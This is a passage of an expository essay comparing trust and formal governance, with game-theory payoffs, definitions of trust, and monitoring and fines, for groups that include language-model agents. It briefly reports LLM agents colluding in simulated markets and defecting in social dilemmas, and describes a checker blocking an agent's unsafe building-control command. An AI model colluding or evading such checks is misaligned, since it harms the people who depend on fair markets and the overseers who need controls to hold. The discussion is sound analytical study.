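# Trust and formal governance as ways of coordinating groups of people and AI agents

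## The problem that trust and governance both solve

Trust and formal governance are two ways of getting the members of a group to work together. Roughly, members who trust one another are willing to depend on each other because of what the others are like. Under formal governance, members have explicit rules, and someone checks their conduct and penalises those who break the rules. Most groups use both. A hospital's managers, for example, try to hire conscientious nurses and also audit the drug cupboard.

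Some groups now include language-model agents, which are AI systems that use a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) to take actions towards a goal. An agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists business decisions, financial trading and commerce between agents among the uses that developers are working on. In all of these, an agent will meet other agents whose principals want something different.

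Whoever the members are, they face a problem that a small example with numbers makes plain.

### A task to keep or to entrust

Suppose A has a task that B would do better. If A does it alone, A gets 4 units of value and B gets 4 from other work. If A entrusts it to B and B honours the trust by doing the job properly, each gets 10. But B can betray the trust, for instance by taking an advance payment and skimping on the work, in which case B gets 16 and A gets nothing. The two meet only once, nobody else will hear what happened, and no court or manager will step in afterwards.

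| What happens | A gets | B gets | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the task | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A entrusts it, B honours the trust | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A entrusts it, B betrays the trust | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Suppose that each cares only about their own payoff, and that each knows the other's numbers and knows that the other will act on them. To work out what they will do, start from the last decision and reason back to the first, a method that game theorists call backward induction:

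1. Once B has the task, honouring the trust pays 10 and betraying it pays 16. B betrays.
2. A can work this out in advance, so entrusting the task is worth 0 to A, not 10.
3. Keeping the task is worth 4. A keeps it, and both end with 4.

Together they get 8 units instead of a possible 20, even though both players reasoned correctly. B also does badly, because A foresees the betrayal and so B never gets the chance to take the 16 units. B would gladly give up the option to betray if it could do so in a way A would believe. A promise alone is not enough, because once B has the task, it would still get 16 units by betraying A and only 10 by keeping its word.

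Economists call this a trust game. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, trace the two-choice version to David Kreps. In his game, neither player gets anything without trust, and each gets $10 if the second player honours it. If the second player abuses it, the first loses $5 and the second gains $15. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi also give the conditions under which other payoffs keep the same structure. A must prefer honoured trust to no trust, and no trust to betrayal (here 10 > 4 > 0). B must prefer betraying to honouring, and honouring to not being trusted (16 > 10 > 4). With any payoffs in that order, a self-interested A won't trust a self-interested B. EconPort, an economics teaching site, has a version in which staying out gives each player $5 and a betrayal gives the second player $20. The same backward reasoning leads the first player to stay out, so each gets $5.

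Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi also take from Coleman four features of a trust situation: A chooses freely, B chooses later, B can betray A only if A entrusts the task, and a betrayal leaves A worse off than if A had kept it. The order of moves matters because if B had to do the job before A handed anything over, A could look at the result.

The problem is much older than game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) quotes David Hume on two neighbouring farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would profit if they helped each other. But the farmer who helps first would have to rely on the other's gratitude and expects none, so each works alone and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

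### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

A social dilemma arises when each member of a group gains by not cooperating, but all are better off if all cooperate. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects held separately, each of whom does better by confessing no matter what the other does. The table below shows the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues use. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

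| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two players each start with 1 unit and choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives up 1 unit, and the other player gains 2. Defecting leaves a player with 3 units instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and end up with 1 each, though they would have had 2 each if both had cooperated.

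Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not one, since either player could go from 2 to 3 by defecting. In the task example, it is also an equilibrium for A to keep the task when B would betray if given it. If A alone switched, A would fall from 4 to 0, and if B alone switched, nothing would change, because B never gets the task. An equilibrium therefore need not be a good outcome, or even a sensible one to settle for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran the first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, seem to have valued the game as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

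In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and can see this from their own payoffs alone. A, by contrast, does best by entrusting the task if B is going to honour the trust, and keeps it only because of what A expects from B. Strictly speaking, the task is therefore a one-sided social dilemma, in which only B gains by not cooperating. *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation* (Raub, Buskens and Corten, 2014) defines a social dilemma broadly enough to include this case, as a situation in which individually rational behaviour leads to an outcome that is worse for every actor than cooperation would have been.

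In larger groups, everyone usually faces the temptation. Tewolde and colleagues include a three-player public goods game in which each player starts with 1 unit and may put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half, and the three players then split it equally, whether or not they contributed. A player who contributes therefore gives up 1 unit and gets back only 0.5 from it. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5, and if none do, each ends with 1. If only one holds back, that player ends with 2 and the contributors end with 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed.

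All of this assumes that players care only about their own payoffs, but Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report that people in laboratory experiments are far more trusting, and more trustworthy, than the theory predicts. Not all of this behaviour is trust. In an experiment by Cox, first players could send money that tripled on the way to a second player. They sent $5.97 on average when the second player could return some of it, and $3.63 when the second player could return nothing. The $3.63 can only reflect generosity or something like it, so the amount people send in these games overstates how much they expect to get back. Language models have behaved more as the theory predicts. When Tewolde and colleagues had six of them play one-off social dilemmas, all but the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. However, the instructions told each model to maximise its own points, which largely made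 it the self-interested player that the theory assumes.

### When a shared expectation is enough

In some coordination problems, no one is tempted to defect. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses the standard example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which two players each pick one of two options, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The paper applies this to two drivers choosing a side of the road. The game has two Nash equilibria, both drivers on the left and both on the right, and neither driver cares which.

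Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a problem of pure coordination. Once drivers expect each other to keep right, a driver who moves to the left gains nothing and risks a collision. Lewis saw conventions as arbitrary solutions to recurring problems of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes his view, they perpetuate themselves because nobody has reason to deviate while others conform. Drivers need only a shared expectation, which can come from an announcement, habit or a painted line. They do not have to think well of one another, and they do not need a penalty for driving on the wrong side, at least as long as they are sober and paying attention. Speeding is different because a driver can gain by it.

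The stag hunt lies between the road and the task. Two hunters get 4 each if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who turns up, so hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium, but so is hunting hare separately. Going after the stag is worthwhile only if the chance that the partner will come is better than three in four, so doubt about the partner can stop a hunter from trying. Choosing in turn removes that doubt, because the second hunter, seeing the first go after the stag, does best by joining in. A and B already choose in turn, but it does not help them, because B's best reply to A's trust is to betray it.

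### A first, rough distinction

The two obvious places to intervene in the example are A's doubt about B and B's temptation. As a rough first distinction, trust changes what A believes about B, while governance changes what B stands to gain or lose.

A's belief about B can lead A to entrust the task even when B's payoffs are the same as before. If A thinks B will honour the trust with probability *p*, entrusting the task is worth 10*p* to A on average and keeping it is worth 4, so A does better to entrust it whenever *p* is above 0.4. The earlier backward reasoning rested on the assumption that B is purely self-interested, which made *p* zero. If A thinks instead that half the people like B do a job properly once they have taken it on, entrusting is worth 5 and A hands the task over. A may be wrong about B, in which case A gets 0 instead of 4, while the joint total still rises from 8 to 16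 and all of it goes to B.

People seem to want better odds than this arithmetic requires. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser in which the first player could take a safe 10, or trust a partner and get 15 if the partner honoured the trust and 8 if not. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, trusting is worthwhile if the chance of getting 15 is above two in seven. Participants set a higher minimum chance when the outcome depended on another person's choice than when it depended on a lottery with the same payoffs for them. People seem to dislike the risk of betrayal itself, apart from the money they could lose, which would push A's threshold above 0.4.

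A penalty can solve the problem by changing B's payoffs, without changing A's opinion of B's character. If an official is certain to discover a betrayal and fine B 7 units for it, B gets 9 by betraying and 10 by honouring the trust, so B honours it. A foresees this and entrusts the task, and both get 10. Any certain penalty above 6 has this effect, because B gains 6 by betraying when there is no penalty. Entrusting and honouring are now a Nash equilibrium, and the dilemma is gone. B never pays the fine, but somebody has to pay the official. If that costs more than the 12 units of joint gain, the two are better off with A doing the task alone.

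This formula needs testing, which later sections do. Governance also has to work through A's beliefs, because an A who has never heard of the fine, or who doubts that anyone will collect it, still keeps the task. Reputation further blurs the line between trust and governance. Suppose that B works for many clients who talk to each other, and does A's job properly in order to get the next one. A expects good conduct from B, as someone who trusts B would, but A expects it because of what B stands to lose, and no rule or official is involved. It is not obvious whether A trusts B or has merely noticed that good conduct is in B's interest.

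## What trust is, and how it differs from reliance and assurance

Reliance means counting on something or someone to behave in a certain way, whatever the reason for the behaviour. People rely on bridges, bus timetables and the greed of competitors. Suppose again that B does A's job properly in order to win the next client, and that A, knowing this, hands the task over. A now relies on B. Whether A also trusts B depends on what turns reliance into trust, and writers on trust disagree about that.

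Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought* sets out some points on which economists broadly agree. Trust involves risk, so "I trust your family is well" does not count. It also involves a choice, because someone who has no alternative to dealing with a person would do so whether or not they trusted that person. Finally, people trust someone to do something in particular. The political theorist Russell Hardin calls trust a "three-part relation", in which A trusts B to do X but may well not trust B to do Y.

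### Trust as a probability

At the end of a 1988 collection of essays, the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent expects another to perform some action. He thought the contributors were converging on this definition. A subjective probability is a person's own degree of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to Gambetta, when A calls B trustworthy, A means that B is likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, for A to consider cooperating with B.

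How likely is likely enough? Another sociologist, James Coleman, treated the decision as a bet. Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, quotes his rule: take the bet if the chance of winning, relative to the chance of losing, is greater than the possible loss relative to the possible gain. In the task example, A stands to lose 4 units or gain 6. With *p* again as the chance that B honours the trust, the rule gives the same threshold as before:

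*p* / (1 − *p*) > 4 / 6, that is, *p* > 0.4.

More generally, with a possible loss L and a possible gain G, *p* has to be greater than L / (L + G). It probably had to be higher in Coleman's own example. A Norwegian shipowner needed £200,000 to pay an Amsterdam shipyard for repairs. He telephoned a manager at Hambros, a London merchant bank, who lent him the money without a contract. If the bank stood to make £10,000 on the loan (a figure invented for this calculation), the manager had to be more than 95% sure of getting the money back.

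The rule is useful, but it makes Gambetta's definition look odd. Suppose A puts B's chance of honouring the trust at 0.5 and entrusts the task. If A then gets better at the work, so that keeping the task is worth 8 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 0.8 and A keeps the task. A still puts B's chance at 0.5, but that is no longer "high enough", so by Gambetta's definition A has stopped trusting B.

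It seems better to separate what A thinks of B from whether A relies on B. In a passage quoted in Omicini and Ricci's *Coordination and Trust in MAS*, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone distinguish trust as a "psychological attitude" from trust as the decision and act of relying on someone. If A gets better at doing the work, A's decision changes but A's view of B stays the same. A can also rely on B without having the attitude, for example when A is ill and hands B the task despite thinking badly of B. Experimenters who record how much money people send to a partner observe the decision and have to infer the attitude.

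The number also leaves out A's reasons. Imagine three people who each put B's chance of honouring the trust at 0.5. The first has known B for years and thinks B is conscientious about half the time. The second thinks B is a crook who will honour the trust only if a certain inspector is on duty, and puts the chance of that at 0.5. The third has heard that B decides such things by tossing a coin. Under Coleman's rule, all three should make the same choice, and the rule works well for a single decision. But if the inspector retires, only the second person has to revise the estimate. And the first is the only one who could feel personally let down by B.

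In another passage that Furlong quotes, the economist Partha Dasgupta argues that to know whether B will keep a promise, A needs to know something about both B's disposition and the circumstances. Even a generally honest person may cheat if the incentives are strong enough. A single probability that B will keep the promise combines disposition and circumstances, and A can't work out either one from it.

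A may not have a usable probability. Economists often follow Frank Knight in separating risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Heim (2013) argues in *How much Trust can Economists Cope with?* that trust belongs mainly to uncertainty, since someone with well-grounded odds would have little need to speak of trust. Möllering's review of two decades of argument about trust and calculation also identifies the experience of uncertainty as a pivotal issue. If A has never met B or anyone like B, knowing that the threshold is exactly 0.4 doesn't help much, even if A always has some vague degree of confidence in B, as defenders of the probability account can answer.

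### Interest, goodwill and willingness to be vulnerable

Hardin explains A's confidence by describing trust as "encapsulated interest". A trusts B when A believes that B's own interests include A's, at least in the matter at hand, usually because B wants their relationship to continue. If B hopes to work for A again next year, B has a reason to care how this job turns out for A. If they meet only once, as in the original example, B has no such reason unless B happens to care about A. Trust in Hardin's sense is a belief, so A can't simply decide to have it, and it can be right or wrong.

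The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill towards you, which exposes you to betrayal as well as disappointment. Her best-known illustration is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had stayed in bed one day, the neighbours would have had the wrong time, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on any concern for them. Cohen takes from Baier the test that any definition of trust must explain why someone who fails us after we trusted them has wronged us. Defining trust as a probability fails this test, because nobody is wronged when an event that had a 90% chance of happening doesn't happen.

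Goodwill seems too narrow a basis for trust, though. A patient may trust a surgeon who has no particular feelings about the patient but takes pride in operating well. Likewise, B may dislike A and still do the job properly because B is conscientious. In both cases the trusting person counts on the other's character and could reasonably feel wronged by careless work.

In 1995 the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". This willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, and must hold whether or not that person can monitor or control the other. The definition fits the distinction between attitude and act, because A can be willing to depend on B without ever doing so. But as Cohen points out, the three say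 their definition parallels Gambetta's with vulnerability added. It still does not specify why A expects B to behave well.

A more useful definition combines willingness with a reason. Trust is willingness to depend on another who could harm you, because you expect good conduct from their character or their regard for you. Trustworthiness is the quality in the other party that makes this trust correct. It is harder to say what would count as character or regard in software. If A counts on B only because B wants to win the next client, A does not trust B by this definition, although A might on Hardin's account. The definition therefore excludes much of business life, and at least one economist thought it should exclude all of it.

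### Williamson's argument

Oliver Williamson studied why firms organise their dealings as they do. He argued against the word "trust" in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1993) and, more briefly, in a companion article, *Opportunism and its Critics* (Williamson, 1993).

1. Some people are opportunistic, which for Williamson means that they pursue their own interests "with guile". Most people are not like this most of the time, but it is costly to find out in advance who is. A bare promise is therefore weak protection.
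2. Far-sighted parties see the danger before they sign. They either charge for it in the price or agree on a safeguard, such as a penalty for walking away.
3. They go ahead if they expect to gain, taking the price, the danger and the safeguard together.
4. This calculation explains why they made the deal. If we add that they trusted each other, we explain nothing more, and we may mislead people into thinking that something besides calculation was at work.
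5. Real trust, as found among family, friends and lovers, involves no monitoring, a readiness to think well of the other person and an all-or-nothing attitude to the relationship. Calculating people do not behave like this.
6. So "calculative trust is a contradiction in terms", and people who study commerce should do without the word.

In an invented example, a supplier has to spend 100 on a mould that is useful for only one customer's order, and there is a one in five chance that the customer will walk away without paying. To break even on average, the supplier has to charge 125, because four-fifths of 125 is 100. If the customer guarantees payment either way, and the guarantee costs the supplier 5 to arrange, the supplier can charge 105, so the customer will prefer to give the guarantee. Williamson notes that people who speak in terms of trust would call the deal with the safeguard the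 "high trust" one. He thinks it is clearer to say that the customer made a credible commitment.

I think Williamson is right about cases like this. When B honours A's trust because a fine of 7 is certain to follow otherwise, the fine explains everything that happens, and if A knows about it, A needs no view of B's character. Williamson also points out that a good contract may allow for breach when carrying it out would be wasteful, whereas it is strange to speak of breaching someone's trust efficiently. So a contract and a trusting relationship do seem to be different.

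Cohen, however, separates two claims in the argument. Steps 1 to 4 support the claim that talk of trust is redundant. The claim that calculative trust is a contradiction needs step 5, which is about the nature of real trust, not safeguards. Step 4 is also weaker than it looks. Williamson explains the Hambros loan by saying that the bank knew the shipowner best and had the best prospect of future business with him, but Cohen objects that nobody worked out the bank's expected return. Williamson assumed that calculation explains what business people do and then found a case that could be read that way. The laboratory trust games are also a problem for his view, because people in them entrust money to strangers more often than self-interested calculation predicts.

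### Replies to Williamson

The legal scholar Richard Craswell (1993), in *On the Uses of "Trust"*, accepted much of the economics but questioned the exception for personal life. In the central passage, quoted by the sociologist Lucien Karpik, Craswell argued that people may believe they act for non-calculative reasons, but if they always do what a calculating person would do, the calculative theory is the simpler explanation and can leave out their mental states. Perhaps spouses should not think of each other in terms of gains and losses, but an economist would not necessarily be wrong to model them as if they did. Craswell thought the theories should be judged by how accurately they describe behaviour, in families as well as firms.

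Craswell saw one possible reason for economists not to talk about every relationship as a calculation. People might pick up the habit and be unable to drop it at home. But according to Heim, he doubted that this happens on a large scale.

In his answer, *Calculated Trust, a Reply to Craswell's Comment on Williamson* (Williamson, 1993), Williamson discussed how people use the word "trust" after a deal has succeeded or failed. Heim quotes him as objecting that, without further evidence, crediting trust when a complex deal succeeds and blaming distrust when it fails is "merely an ex post rationalization". An explanation based on trust should rest on something other than the deal's success. Heim replies that Williamson does much the same thing when he looks back at successful deals and finds hidden safeguards in them. Both complaints seem right to me. To tell the explanations apart, we would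 need to know what people do when the safeguards disappear.

Cohen answers that Williamson confuses what trust is with why people trust. On his definition, A trusts B to do something when A relies on B's commitment to do it. The commitment may be explicit, like a promise, or implicit in a role, like a taxi driver's commitment to take reasonable care. It puts B under an obligation, so B wrongs A by failing to meet it. But A's reasons for accepting the commitment can be entirely calculating. Suppose A finds that B finished 47 of the last 50 jobs properly, compares B with three rivals, and works out that B offers the best expected return. If A then relies on B's commitment to do the job, A trusts B, even though A chose B by calculation.

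Under this definition, if A needs an enforceable contract before going ahead, or insists on monitoring the work, then to that extent A does not trust B. So a hospital that audits its drug cupboard does not fully trust its nurses with the drugs, although it may trust them to be kind to patients.

Cohen anticipates Williamson's objection that B's commitment adds nothing if the expected profit was enough to make A go ahead anyway. He replies that A has given up the means of controlling B, so if market conditions change, B's commitment might be all that A has left. Cohen accepts that a deal made on trust and one made as a pure bet can look identical from outside, since the difference lies in what A was relying on. He suggests that researchers look for deals in which the parties gave up contracts and monitoring, and then ask them why. Interviews are imperfect evidence, because business people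 may like to describe their bets as trust, but they give researchers something besides the outcome to go on.

James (2014), in *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too*, reaches a similar conclusion. If safeguards guarantee that B will behave, A is not vulnerable and cannot be betrayed. But real agreements involve uncertainty, so James argues that a person can calculate carefully and still be open to betrayal. Such a person has to rely partly on the moral dispositions of others. Cohen prefers to base trust on a particular commitment rather than on someone's general moral character. This may make little practical difference to A's decision, since a commitment from someone with no scruples isn't worth much.

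Reich-Graefe (2014), in *Calculative trust*, disagrees with both Williamson and Cohen. He holds that trust is always calculative, and that people have to hide the calculation from each other and from themselves for trust to work. He calls this "double-blind calculativeness" and concludes that non-calculative trust is the real contradiction in terms. He is probably partly right, since people do sometimes keep a rough mental tally of favours among friends. But I worry that the theory is hard to test. If a person who shows no sign of calculating counts as someone who has hidden it well, it is difficult to say what would count against the theory. Cohen can also grant that every instance of trust has some calculation behind it, because his point is that relying on B's commitment is different from the calculation that led A to do so.

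I find Cohen's separation of the two questions convincing. Williamson gives good reasons not to call cooperation "trust" when it is secured by safeguards. But he does not show that people stop trusting when good evidence supports their trust, and it would be strange if people could only really trust by ignoring evidence.

### Trust and assurance

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi distinguished trust from the assurance that safeguards provide. For Yamagishi, assurance is confidence that others will cooperate because their incentives leave them no better choice, whereas trust is an expectation of goodwill. He illustrated the difference with an imaginary machine based on a Japanese children's rhyme, in which whoever breaks a promise must swallow a thousand needles. The machine sits in a person's throat and delivers the needles if they lie. You could be sure that this person would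 tell you the truth, but you wouldn't learn from it whether they were honest.

A little arithmetic shows why it matters which of the two A has. Let *q* be the chance that B would do the job properly even with no penalty, and let *r* be the chance that the incentives are strong enough to hold a B who would not. Then the chance that B honours the trust is

*p* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*.

Suppose A lives in a small village and thinks poorly of B (*q* = 0.2), but is confident that gossip and exclusion will make B behave (*r* = 0.9). Then *p* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.92. Now suppose instead that there are no incentives, but A thinks very well of B (*q* = 0.92), so *p* is again 0.92. In both cases A entrusts the task. If the village breaks up and *r* falls to zero, the first A's *p* drops to 0.2, below the threshold of 0.4, and A takes the task back. The second A still entrusts the task, but runs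 the different risk of having misjudged B.

Assurance often depends on trust in the people who enforce it, because someone has to detect betrayals and collect fines. Furlong quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that police and courts are themselves services that people buy and sell, so we still have to ask why they do what they have agreed to do.

Yamagishi argued that tight-knit groups, where few people cheat, can have a great deal of assurance but little trust in strangers. Members watch each other and can punish anyone who misbehaves, so they rarely have to judge anyone's character. They can't punish strangers in the same way, and they have had little practice in working out which strangers are honest. In the surveys he compared, Americans expressed more trust in people in general than Japanese respondents did, despite Japan's reputation for close and stable relationships.

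Yamagishi argues that this caution can make people miss better opportunities. Suppose that A's neighbours are practically certain to do the job and earn A 10 units, while an outsider with rare skills would earn A 20 by doing it properly and 0 by cheating. A should choose the outsider if the outsider is more likely than not to be honest. But if A thinks that only one person in five behaves well without being watched, A will stay with the neighbours and never find out whether that estimate was too low. The argument seems plausible to me, but the survey comparison supports it less than it might appear to. Two countries differ in many ways besides how tight-knit their groups are, and people in different places may mean different things by the same answer.

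The surveys measure generalised trust, the researchers' term for trust in people at large. The usual question is whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful in dealing with people. Trust in a particular person depends on what you know about them, while generalised trust is your default when you know nothing. Someone can easily have one without the other. They may trust three old friends completely and nobody else, or trust most people but refuse to lend money to a particular cousin. The survey question also mixes trust with caution. You can believe that most people are honest and still lock your bicycle, because it takes only one thief to steal it.

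### A cashier, a frightened debtor and a lost wallet

A shop owner leaves a cashier in charge of the till, with a camera overhead, and is nearly certain that the cash will be right. By Gambetta's definition, this is trust if the owner forms the expectation before checking the recording. By Baier's, it is not trust if the owner counts only on the cashier's fear of getting caught. For Hardin, it depends on whether the cashier cares about keeping the owner's good opinion, as distinct from staying out of court. For Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, it depends on whether the owner would still leave the cashier alone if the camera broke. An owner who would not has assurance, while one who would, and who has the camera only because the insurers insist on it, may well trust the cashier. Whether the camera affects how the cashier feels about the job and the owner is a separate, empirical question.

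A man who has promised to repay a loan might do so only because he fears the lender's violent brother. If the lender is counting on that fear, she has assurance rather than trust. If she instead knows nothing about her brother's reputation and believes the borrower is a man of his word, she does trust him, but her trust is mistaken even though he repays in full. Trust depends on her reasons for expecting repayment and trustworthiness on his reasons for repaying, so an observer can't judge either from the repayments alone.

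Baier proposed a moral test, which Heim describes, of whether a relationship would survive if each party knew what the other was relying on. The lender who believed in the borrower's honesty would probably stop lending if she learned about her brother. A borrower who learns that only fear secures his repayments has a reason to look for protection or move away. But two people who find out that each has been counting on the other's sense of fairness will, if anything, be pleased.

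A stranger who finds a wallet in the street and returns it with the money inside has behaved in a trustworthy way, but it is hard to say that anyone trusted them. The owner dropped the wallet by accident and never chose to depend on the finder. The finder had also made no commitment for the owner to rely on, so on Cohen's definition, a finder who kept the money would have done wrong without betraying anyone's trust. An owner who waits a day before cancelling the cards because they think most people are decent does show generalised trust.

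The finder's behaviour is also much better evidence of character than the cashier's. Suppose half of all people are honest, and that honest finders return a wallet 90% of the time and dishonest ones 10%. After getting the wallet back, the owner should put the chance that the finder is honest at 90%. Suppose half of all cashiers are honest too, but that under a camera the honest ones have the right money in the till 99% of the time and the dishonest ones 95%. After one correct till, the shop owner should put the chance that the cashier is honest at about 51%, up from 50%.

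## What formal governance is, and what its rules leave out

The camera over the shop's till does little by itself. The owner has to tell the cashier not to pocket cash, somebody has to look at the recording, and the owner has to be able to dismiss a thief. If the cashier says the missing £20 was a refund, somebody has to decide whether to believe it. When the shop starts selling on credit, somebody has to be able to change the rules for the till.

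Formal governance consists of explicit rules and named bodies or procedures that monitor conduct, settle disputes, impose sanctions and change the rules. If A gives B a job, the rule might be that B must do it to an agreed standard. An inspector checks the finished work, an arbitrator hears B's complaint that A's instructions were unclear, an official collects any fine, and a trade association can amend the standard. If B is dishonest, B may also face gossip and lose business, but no official imposes these penalties, so they count as informal enforcement.

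A rule may achieve little if it isn't enforced. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents in simulated markets. A written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement, while enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

Enforcing a rule mostly means adding more rules. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (roughly, "where there is law, there is punishment"), Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum give an example based on organ transplants in Spain. A "substantive norm" forbids the transplant organisation to use racial data when it allocates organs. A "check norm" requires an inspecting authority to make random checks every two months, and a "reaction norm" requires a fine for a hospital that breaks the rule. If the institution relies on complaints instead of its own checks, it also needs something like a tribunal to find out whether the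 complaints are true.

The monitors can be the members themselves, bystanders or a central body, as *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes for groups of software agents. Their findings can also lead to changes in the rules. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a supervising program that compares agents' behaviour with the current rules and the system's overall objectives, then decides whether to revise the rules. Checking the objectives matters because members can fully obey a rule that doesn't serve those objectives.

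### Preventing betrayal or punishing it

An institution can also make a forbidden act impossible instead of punishing it. Researchers who design rules for software agents call this "regimentation" and reserve "enforcement" for detecting violations and responding to them. An online shop regiments payment by holding the goods until the customer has agreed to the charge. A tax office can't make evasion impossible, so it relies on enforcement through audits and fines.

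Grossi and colleagues compare three ways to run a chess match between software agents. If the program accepts only legal moves, nobody can cheat. If it accepts any move but a flawless referee catches every illegal one, a player can still make an illegal move on purpose, perhaps to distract the opponent, and take the penalty. If the referee is fallible, a player may get away with cheating. They suggest that trust may start to matter in this last match, because a player who passes up a chance to cheat unnoticed earns some credit with the opponent.

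Prevention stops the harm from happening, but it needs a barrier that works, and designers often can't build one. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds the problem of emergencies, in which a driver may have good reason to break the speed limit. A car that could not exceed the limit would delay an urgent trip to hospital. Prevention can also be slow. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service whose couriers wait while each customer opens the parcel and confirms that nothing is broken. This would prevent customers from receiving damaged parcels, but they would have to stay at home for every delivery.

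In practice an institution will probably prevent some acts and punish others. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) gives an invented example of prevention in an office building on a summer afternoon. The electricity grid requests a 120-kilowatt cut in the building's demand for two hours. The software agent that runs the building offers 150 kilowatts, because the payment rises with the size of the cut, and plans to let the rooms warm up to achieve it. Another program checks the agents' commands before they reach the cooling plant. It predicts 27.5 degrees on the top floor, give or take one degree, so the temperature could reach 28.5. That is above the absolute limit of 28, so the command does not run. Within 30 seconds, the agent proposes cooling the building beforehand and cutting only 120 kilowatts. The worst case is now 27.9 degrees,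 so the plan goes ahead.

Ghoroghi would block a command when the harm is immediate, falls on people who can't renegotiate, and is quick to check. The building's carbon emissions don't meet these conditions, so auditors would settle them later against the meter. The rules also differ in how hard they are to change. The tenants' agent may relax the normal comfort range by a degree for payment, but raising the ceiling requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature. This is an untested proposal, and which plans it blocks depends heavily on the one-degree margin. Ghoroghi concedes that real margins are commonly larger. With a margin of two degrees, the program would have blocked the second plan too.

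A third party could prevent B from taking A's money and skimping on the job by holding the payment until the job is finished. This works only if the third party can tell a good job from a skimped one.

### How large a fine, and how many inspections

If B remains able to betray, the fine has to do the work. A fine of 7 units was enough when detection was certain, but inspectors miss things. Let *q* now stand for the chance that an inspector detects a betrayal (no longer, as before, for the chance that B is honest anyway), and let *F* be the fine. B gets 10 by honouring the trust and 16 − *qF* on average by betraying it. If B cares only about the average, B honours the trust when

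*qF* > 6.

Suppose an inspection costs 10 units and always reveals whether B skimped. The inspector can save money by checking only some jobs, chosen at random.

| Share of jobs inspected (*q*) | Fine must exceed | Average cost of inspection | What remains of the 12 units gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 75% | 8 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| 40% | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| 20% | 30 | 2 | 10, if B could pay the fine |

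Higher fines let the inspector check fewer jobs, but only if B can pay them. If the inspector checks 20% of jobs (*q* = 0.2), the fine must exceed 30 to deter betrayal, but a B with no savings has only the 16 units gained by betraying. Taking all 16 whenever B is caught lowers the average payoff from betraying to 12.8, which is still more than the 10 B gets by not betraying. If 16 is the most anyone can collect, the inspector has to check more than 37.5% of jobs.

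Inspecting jobs is worthwhile only if inspections are cheap enough. If each inspection cost 35 units instead of 10, inspecting 40% of jobs would cost an average of 14 units per job, more than the 12 units it secures.

Grossi and colleagues mention one remedy, a deposit that members pay when they join and from which the institution takes any fines. With a deposit of 31 units, inspecting one job in five would be enough. But B would have to tie up 31 units to do a job that pays 10, and an honest newcomer may not be able to afford that.

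A fine can also compensate the victim, which makes it a kind of insurance. Suppose the inspector checks 30% of jobs and any fine of 16 goes to A. B still betrays, because 16 minus an average fine of 4.8 leaves 11.2, still more than B would get by honoring A's trust. A expects the betrayal but entrusts the task anyway, because the fine brings A 4.8 on average, slightly more than the 4 from keeping the task.

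Inspectors sometimes accuse the innocent too. If an inspector wrongly faults a good job with probability *e*, an honest B expects to lose *eF* in fines, and the condition becomes (*q* − *e*)*F* > 6. With *q* at 0.5 and *e* at 0.1, the fine must exceed 15 instead of 12, and at 15 an honest B loses 1.5 units on average to unjust fines. A hearing that clears innocent people therefore treats them more fairly and also strengthens the incentive to be honest.

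### Rules that the members make themselves

The official who fines B can be a member of the group. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fisheries, forests, pastures or irrigation water, where each user is tempted to take too much. She found communities that had long managed these resources with rules of their own, although many scholars had assumed that users could not organise themselves and needed a government or a private owner to take over. The rules differed so much from place to place that she stopped looking for a single best set, and in 1990 she proposed eight "design principles" that lasting arrangements seemed to share. Six of them correspond closely to the parts of formal governance.

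| Part of governance | What lasting arrangements had in common |
|---|---|
| Rules | Clear boundaries around the resource and its users; rules that suit local conditions and match costs to benefits |
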